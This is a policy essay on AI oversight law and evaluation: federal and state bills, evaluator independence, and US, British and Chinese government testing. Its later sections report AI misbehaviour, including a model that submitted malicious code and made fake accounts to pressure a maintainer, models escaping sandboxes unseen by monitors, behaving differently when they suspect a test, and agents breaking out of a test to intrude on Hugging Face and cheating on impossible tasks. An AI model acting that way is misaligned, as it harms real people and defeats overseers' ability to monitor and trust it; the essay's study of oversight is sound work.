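Suppose the imaginary chatbot developer has grown very large, and its IVO finds that patient attackers can still get past the chemical weapons filter. The IVO may see unredacted records, question staff and use the company's systems. The company may impose only reasonable security rules that are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The report must describe any material limit on what the IVO could examine.

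On 1 March the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot withhold or edit it before officials see it. The bill does not stop the company and the IVO from discussing a draft in February, however. By 15 March the company must tell the IVO what it has done or will do in response. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

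The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can ask for the full report and the material behind it, which Illinois officials cannot do. If they or a participating state attorney general think the public version redacts too much, the Under Secretary must review the redactions within 30 days. If the IVO concludes that new evidence undermines an earlier report, it must issue a supplementary one within seven days.

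The bill's weak point is that it may not force a developer to act on an IVO's recommendations. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for a developer that retains no IVO, refuses access or fails to answer a report, but its list of violations does not mention ignoring a recommendation. One clause refers to "corrective action obligations", which suggests that the drafters thought they had created some. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". A government lawyer could argue from these phrases that developers must act, but Congress would do better to add a sentence requiring corrective action.

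If the IVO believes the danger is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without a referral. The first step is a provisional order, which can suspend a model's release, internal use or further development. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time.

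A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary has the burden of proof, but courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with fresh findings. A court can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully defies an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

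These powers are strong, but they apply only to imminent catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as "present or impending". Even if an IVO reported every six months that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the Secretary could not issue an order unless the danger met that definition. The company would have to publish embarrassing summaries but could otherwise keep selling the model, because the bill has no ordinary power to halt a model whose risks are excessive but not imminent.

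Germer (2026), writing for accountants in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the bill would begin too late without records made at the time and "truly independent verification". The point about records is a good one, because a company that did not record its reasons for a decision when it made it could invent them before an IVO arrives. The bill requires developers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not specify what they must record while a model is in training.

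### What would become of the state laws

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and evaluation, or incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. One aim is to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to the sponsors' summary cited in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

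This would probably end the main duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, along with the proposed Massachusetts evaluations. A state could argue that the word "new" excludes duties already in force when Congress acted, although a ban on *enforcing* state laws makes little sense if it covers only future ones.

The override's timing is a bigger problem than its scope. It has no delayed start, while developers would have a year from enactment to publish a federal framework and longer to retain an IVO. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, California and New York might have to stop enforcing their framework rules at once, with no federal replacement until March 2028. The override also protects AI developers of every size, including many too small to need an audit under the federal bill.

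In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue developers for violating the federal rules, though they could not make those rules stricter. Together they have more lawyers than a new federal office would, and a different president could not order them to stop.

The value of the exchange depends on how much the states would otherwise do. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), of the legal research group LawAI, called the earlier Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its broad override would make it do more harm than good as written. If Massachusetts enacts its evaluations in January, the states will have more to lose. Delaying the override until federal IVO reports have started would remove the gap and keep the national standard.

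### Anthropic's rival draft

In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework asking Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft still required independent evaluators but gave the government much weaker powers.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
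|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | IVOs licensed by the Under Secretary | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who may tighten the standards | The Under Secretary, by regulation | Only Congress |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| What the court does | Reviews a final order for arbitrariness or legal error | Decides every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator |
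| Reporting an imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

A court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

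*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the main objections. Bullock predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This seems right. Licensing allows the government to expel lenient firms, although it doesn't remove the temptation to be lenient.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft would require the court to consider the harm a blocking order did to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model unblocked. This clause would give a developer an argument against the order even after the government had proved the danger, although a judge is unlikely to overlook that danger, since it would be the government's whole case. Calvin also thought the draft would make a blocking order harder to obtain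 than it is under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) objected that the draft FRONTIER Act was too rigid. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the states could not set them either, so every improvement would need an act of Congress.

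Hashim does think the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, because it has good provisions on company security and addresses both failures to contain a model and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June framework as legislation, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wants in law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". The revision would clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

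That would help, because states could then license evaluators even if Commerce could not. But it would also bring back the differing state rules that a federal law is supposed to replace.

Cimino defended the court's role. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard it against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high" that nobody uses the power. He compared the procedure to emergency orders on workplace safety and chemicals. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold taken from California.

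Mowshowitz replies that, unlike an ordinary hazard such as a dangerous workplace, a frontier model might do something irreversible, so the government should suspend the model first and argue in court afterwards. The evaluator the developer picks may also be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator is weak, Commerce would lack the evidence it needs to persuade a sceptical court.

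The fear of abuse is still reasonable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who disliked a company could take its main product off the market for 45 days before the company could bring an ordinary court challenge. A developer earning $10 billion a year would lose about $1.2 billion. But a fast review after the order, perhaps within a week, is the better protection, because a company can earn back the money it loses to a wrongful suspension. Judges already hear urgent applications that quickly in other fields.

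The FRONTIER Act has its own exclusivity clause, which is relevant to criticism of Anthropic's draft. Under the clause, federal officials other than the Secretary, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's procedure. Both bills would replace improvised federal pressure with a fixed procedure, but the FRONTIER Act's is much shorter.

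### California begins with the evaluators

In September 2026, while Congress was considering who should license verifiers, Newsom signed two California bills on verifiers and AI auditors. SB 813 provides for standards for verification organisations. An earlier version would have given developers some protection from liability. AB 1405 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. The registry is meant to stop unregistered firms from "offering, selling, or conducting a covered AI audit", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

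Neither law includes the shutdown requirement from the vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 still does not require developers to hire any of the firms that California will now oversee.

That order of events makes some sense, though it looks odd, because auditors are scarce and legislators could at least use the register to count them. But the register will arrive a year after Illinois developers have to start hiring auditors, so the first firms to do this work will mostly develop their practices without it.

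A register is also weaker than a licence like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which requires an official to decide that the firm is good enough. A register can show that a firm exists, and perhaps who owns it and what it has done. A client could still pick the most lenient registered firm, unless the standards under SB 813 are strict enough to exclude it.

California's two laws might survive a federal override better than SB 53 would, because the FRONTIER Act displaces state obligations on AI developers, while a duty to register falls on the auditor. A state could therefore still regulate auditors after losing the power to require audits.

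### Who counts as independent

Nearly everyone who can competently test a frontier model learned to do so at a developer, has taken money from one, or depends on developers for access. The laws address these ties in different ways, and some barely address them.

Owning shares in a developer is the most direct conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator's lead researcher once worked for a developer and still owns $3 million of its shares. A harsh report that lowered their value by 2% would cost the researcher $60,000. The same researcher might gain from a harsh report on a competitor. The Illinois and FRONTIER Act bans on financial interests do not make clear whether one employee's shares count. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell, so an evaluator may need to keep that employee off the evaluation.

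The FRONTIER Act would require verification organisations to be independent of the whole industry, so they could not hold shares in a competitor of the developer they assess, as well as in the developer itself. Read literally, the requirement could also exclude any firm that had ever done paid work for a developer, which would leave very few experienced applicants. Its effect will depend largely on whether the Under Secretary disqualifies firms for past work or only requires them to disclose it.

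Funding can create a conflict of interest even when a developer has not hired the evaluator to test its models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to measure models, and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until after OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. The score may have been sound, but the arrangement gave outsiders a reason to doubt it.

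Charities that fund evaluators can themselves have ties to AI developers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has received a grant from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics of the AI safety movement point to connections like this to suggest that evaluators will favour certain companies. A shared funder is weak evidence of bias, far weaker than an overly lenient report. But a law that requires evaluators to disclose their funding lets readers judge for themselves, and it prevents an honest evaluator's connections from being exposed later as if they had been hidden.

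METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has avoided one conflict of interest by declining payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. A developer annoyed by a report could withdraw both, which may hurt a small research group as much as losing a fee. Guaranteed access, as in the FRONTIER Act and the Massachusetts text, therefore protects evaluators' independence and improves their tests.

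Staff also move between developers and evaluators in both directions. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage led policy research there before founding AVERI. People like them know where a company's weak points are likely to be, so a ban on hiring former insiders would make evaluators more independent but less competent. Moves from evaluator to developer are more troubling, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year, at several times the salary, has a reason to be lenient now. Barring the leader of an assessment from joining the client for a year or two would address this with few drawbacks.

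### How many evaluators would be enough

Each conflict-of-interest rule reduces the number of eligible evaluators, which is already small. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes lawmakers as still learning about evaluators' work and its pitfalls. To monitor the shortage, the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative arm, to report each year on how many IVOs are licensed, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry.

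Demand from the top tier alone would be manageable. If five companies counted as very large, they would need at least ten reports a year. If each report took ten people three months, the work would require 25 full-time staff, fewer than the 36 in the European Commission's evaluation unit. Even if the work took four times as many staff, a few medium-sized organisations could do it.

The shortage is of people with particular skills. Few can judge both whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work and whether its safeguards would hold up against an expert, and many of those who can already work for developers or governments. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract this work to specialists while remaining fully responsible for the result, which should let the available experts serve more IVOs. But competing IVOs might then all rely on the same biology laboratory, so its mistakes could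 affect all of their assessments.

The threat to revoke a licence is also weaker when there are only a few verifiers. An Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke the licence of one of three IVOs if the other two could not take on its clients. Large accounting firms have had this kind of protection for decades.

### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers and work under standard terms, so that a company could not bargain over access or publication each time. Over time, new payment arrangements would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. An experiment in India supports this last idea. Changing how pollution auditors were chosen and paid made their reports more accurate.

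The same paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as the best outside evaluators do today. Levels 2 and 3 give the auditor progressively more access and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, the auditor checks continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and the resulting assurance would be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states. The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

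The levels would be useful in law because "independently audited" can currently describe either a week of reading documents or a year inside the company. The Illinois audit is hard to place on the scale, since its auditor need not examine a system. A FRONTIER assessment includes staff interviews, unredacted records and regular reports, so it should exceed level 1. It would fall well short of level 4, because a verifier that sees only what it requests can miss a model or test result it doesn't know exists.

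The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators can apply it now, without a statute, by refusing contracts that don't meet it. Refusing can be hard when a competitor will accept worse terms, but it becomes much easier once a regulator adopts the same minimum. The Under Secretary would be well placed to do this, since the FRONTIER Act directs that official to consider existing best practices when setting the minimum requirements for assessments.

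## Government testing bodies in the United States, Britain and China

The United States, Britain and China all have government bodies that test AI models, but only China's can require developers to submit to testing. The European Commission has a similar power but does not appear to have used it yet. Public institutes are funded by taxes, unlike private verifiers paid by the developer, and can work with secret information that few private firms may see.

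| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A centre in the Commerce Department | The AI Security Institute | The Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices |
| Power to demand a model | None | None | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Only by staying off the Chinese public market |
| When testing happens | Mostly before release, by agreement | Before and after release, by agreement | Before public launch, with inspections later |
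| Effect of a bad result | None set by law | None set by law | No lawful launch until the company fixes the problem |

### The American centre and its agreements

The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's description of the body, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to voluntary standards and voluntary agreements, and nothing in it suggests that the center has the power to demand a model from a developer.

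OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, and CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Under the new deals the centre can test models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

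A bad test result has no fixed legal consequence, but the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, can hurt a company in other ways. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that over the summer the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos after the department raised concerns that users could bypass its guardrails, though the administration later restored access. A developer that can lose its foreign customers this way has a good reason to cooperate with the department's testers, even if its agreement is voluntary.

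The White House also has a voluntary AI security framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations had asked the administration to publish it. Without the text, outsiders could not check whether a company had agreed to testing before release, or what it had promised to do about a bad result. The same month, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor them.

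### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

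The laws and bills on outside evaluators focus almost entirely on independence from the industry, which CAISSI largely has because it doesn't need developers' fees. But the government could also put pressure on its testers. An administration that wants American companies to lead the world might prefer a mild report on their models, while one in a dispute with a particular company might want a harsh report. Testers who answer to the president's staff are more exposed to both pressures than testers in a technical agency.

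AP cites no case in which anyone changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect one because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August. The centre still publishes some material, and NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users, which is open for comment until February 2027. The more serious gap is in published results for the American models that the centre sees before release.

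Some people told AP that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $300,000 for each specialist, including overheads, that would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

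### A bill that would make federal testing compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to end developers' right to refuse government testing. Their Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Anyone who used more than 10^26 computing operations to develop a system would have to take part. This duty has no revenue threshold, unlike the heavier duties in the state laws.

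A developer would have to hand over whatever the department needed for the programme, possibly including the model's code, training data and weights. It could not release the model until it complied. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, whereas most of the American laws and bills set a maximum fine.

The programme would offer classified tests, including red-teaming by people as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and would send each developer a formal report. However, the bill sets no pass mark. If federal testers got a usable chemical weapons procedure out of the imaginary chatbot, they would include this in their report, but the company could still lawfully release the chatbot the next day, as long as it had taken part and handed over its materials.

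The company might not have to wait for the report, because the bill requires it to "participate in the program" but does not specify when participation is complete. A company could argue that it had complied once it had joined and answered every request. An official who wanted to delay a release could also keep asking for more materials. A short clause stating when testing ends would protect both sides.

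The ban also covers only releases outside the developer's custody. A company could use a dangerous model internally for months without breaking the ban, although it would still have to take part in the programme.

These gaps make more sense given that the bill describes the programme as a way of gathering evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could include licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But the risks would arise well before any permanent system was in place, and a temporary power to hold back a model after a very bad result would be compatible with gathering evidence.

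The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. AGORA still listed it as a proposal in February 2026, and it will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass it. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Commerce Department license private verifiers.

### Britain: a respected tester that developers can turn away

Rishi Sunak's government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, can publish its findings, but it has no statutory power to obtain a model and cannot stop a release. It tests models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

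This worked well while companies cooperated, but they could easily stop. Jones, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute beforehand. Only American organisations had access to the model.

Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to a *Politico* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was reportedly also helping to manage CAISSI. A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies".

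The administration then changed its mind, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By early December AISI was publishing results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so access had resumed for at least one company.

A British law could end a company's right to refuse AISI access to its models. The Labour government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it does not appear to have introduced a bill to make access compulsory. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a private member's bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible precursors, which is a different aim from compulsory testing. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

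Even a good British statute would have trouble covering a model like Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations may use. Britain can make testing a condition of selling a model there, but this one is not on sale in Britain, so the British government would still depend on the US government's goodwill for access to it.

### China: a compulsory test with a pass mark

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. Under them, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a company could use a powerful model internally without any filing.

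In China, the company does the first round of testing itself or hires someone to do it. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published a document in February 2024 explaining how to do this testing, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

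The second rule limits needless refusals, which stops developers from making almost any model look safe by having it refuse everything.

The company then sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there test the service with their own questions, and the national office decides whether to accept the filing. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that many of these questions were about politically sensitive subjects, and that the review included models from ByteDance and Alibaba. A company that fails changes its model and tries again. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

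No American or European law on frontier models sets a numerical pass mark like this, but those laws address different risks. Most of the 31 risks in the Chinese test concern what the model says, such as content that goes against "core socialist values", discriminates or infringes someone's rights. The 2024 document also warns companies about models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but sets no test for any of these. A 90% pass rate would be far too low for them, since it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000.

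China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The amendment does not itself create a test for catastrophic risk, so China still has the strictest permission requirements of the three countries and perhaps the least focus on the dangers defined as catastrophic in the American laws.

### What government testers have found

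Developers test their models before governments do, so flaws that government testers find afterwards are some evidence of the value of further testing. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers built an attack that used both flaws and worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Finding the attack required expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI agents, a combination few teams have.

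AISI has tested safeguards on a larger scale. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its red-teamers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. That is progress, because several hours of expert work will deter many people, though not a determined group.

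Governments don't need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Small differences in method can't explain a gap that large, although the American government has an obvious interest in the result.

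AISI made one of its most important findings by accident in July 2026, while testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To see the models' full ability, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm.

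Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across several models and found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of them. Such actions occurred in about one in five of Mythos 5's runs, but in only one of the other models' 79 runs.

The accident seems to have affected the developer's assessment of risk. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cyber evaluations. The card's summary does not name AISI, and other AI agents escaped their tests that summer, so the institute's testing was probably only part of the reason for the change.

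AISI also deserves part of the blame for the incident. It admitted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. People who had never agreed to take part in a government experiment became its targets. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most evaluations only around the end of September, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. During the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "critical" for cyber abilities. AISI tested Astra, but presumably without its riskiest cyber tests.

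The institute's results of 2 December 2026 came from planned experiments. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's pre-deployment tests to study how easily a monitor can catch a misbehaving AI agent. They found that many of the properties that make detection possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In one experiment, the researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

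The 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all runs. If the refusal rate was the same in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Google and OpenAI reported similar declines for their own models, so here the government testers mostly confirmed what developers were seeing. They also compared models across companies. AISI can give the same test to unreleased models from competing companies, which a developer can't do because its rivals are unlikely to share theirs.

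These examples show that competent developers miss serious flaws that outsiders can find. They don't show how much government testing finds on average, because institutes and companies choose which findings to publish and have little reason to announce a test that found nothing new.

### Models that suspect a test

The December study also describes a problem for every kind of tester. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技. A clean result is therefore less reassuring, because the model may behave well only when it suspects a test.

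Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of runs where it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in a fraction *a* of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − *a*) × *q*.

With *a* = 0.96 and *q* = 5%, the failure rate in testing is 0.2%. Testers would expect one failure in 500 runs, compared with 25 in 500 runs of ordinary use in which the model does not suspect a test. If 3,000 trials produced no failures, only about 120 of them would be informative. By the rule of three, the testers could then rule out only failure rates above 2.5%, instead of the 0.1% they could reach if all 3,000 were informative.

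That is a worst case, because the 96% figure does not measure any change in behaviour. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, using bad arguments, that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

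Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such a result as important evidence of a fault, even though a developer might want to dismiss it because the model "knew" that it was only a test. This seems right, because the model's belief was wrong in July, and an agent that attacks people whenever it can persuade itself that they are imaginary is dangerous. Good behaviour by a suspicious model deserves more doubt, because the suspicion itself may explain it.

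The model reacts to signs that the situation is artificial, so it makes little difference who employs the tester, and developers face the same problem. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internals and judged in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, puts the share for Mythos 5.1 at 35% and complains that Anthropic offers little estimate of which way the awareness changes behaviour, or by how much. The 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things, so they do not show that the model was more suspicious of the government than of Anthropic.

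Newer models behaved better in tests after the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic, the two organisations that know the incident best, disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. A law that only requires more tests would not settle the question. More realistic tests would help, as would records of how models behave in ordinary use. Developers hold most of those records, so an outside tester needs a right to see them as well as the model.

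### How much a state tester is worth

A government's biggest advantage in testing AI models is the knowledge it already has about weapons. A private chemist can judge whether a model's instructions would work, but staff at a government weapons laboratory may also know which steps real groups have tried and failed to complete. They cannot share this with a private evaluator who lacks a security clearance. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, and CAISI's classified testing allows something similar in the United States. This is a strong argument for having the state do at least some of the testing for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risks.

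If a test relies on classified knowledge, the public and most scientists cannot check its conclusion. They have to trust the institute, which is harder when its staff report to politicians.

Government testers charge developers no fee, which is an advantage over hired evaluators, but that does not make a government neutral. It may buy the same models for its army, want the developer to beat foreign rivals, or hope the developer will invest in the country. AISI also depends on developers for access, as METR does, so it could lose access to the next model if it published a very harsh report. Compulsory testing would remove that risk and probably make published findings franker and more complete.

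Limited capacity is the easiest weakness to fix, but even if CAISI's budget grew eightfold, to about the British level, it would still be tiny compared with what the largest developers spend on AI development in a year. Finding specialists, who are scarce, would take longer than finding the money.

Protecting CAISI from political control requires different measures. A fixed term would make its director harder to dismiss within days. If CAISI had to publish a summary of every pre-release test by a set date, with only security-sensitive details removed, a missing report would be easy to notice. Congress could require both without giving CAISI any power over developers.

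Those rules would make interference more awkward, but an administration could still choose which questions its testers asked. Making a government institute the only outsider with access to a model would be unwise. A private evaluator that had tested the same version could notice any serious omission from an official report and disclose it without the White House's permission.

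## The Hugging Face breach investigation and embedded evaluators

A private evaluator can contradict an official account only if it can see the evidence and publish its findings. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers a limited chance to do both after its AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Within weeks, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic offered to go further by hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work in a developer's offices with nearly the same access as an employee.

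### Three researchers, six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out their terms in unusual detail. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July:

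- Which models took part, and were any of them not meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to the behaviour?

The answer to the last question was useful, although OpenAI's request to include it could look like an attempt to blame the test. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the required route. Agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat.

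The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and they substantially expanded and revised their report each time. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. If the work had ended on schedule, the report would have relied on a much smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation.

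The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

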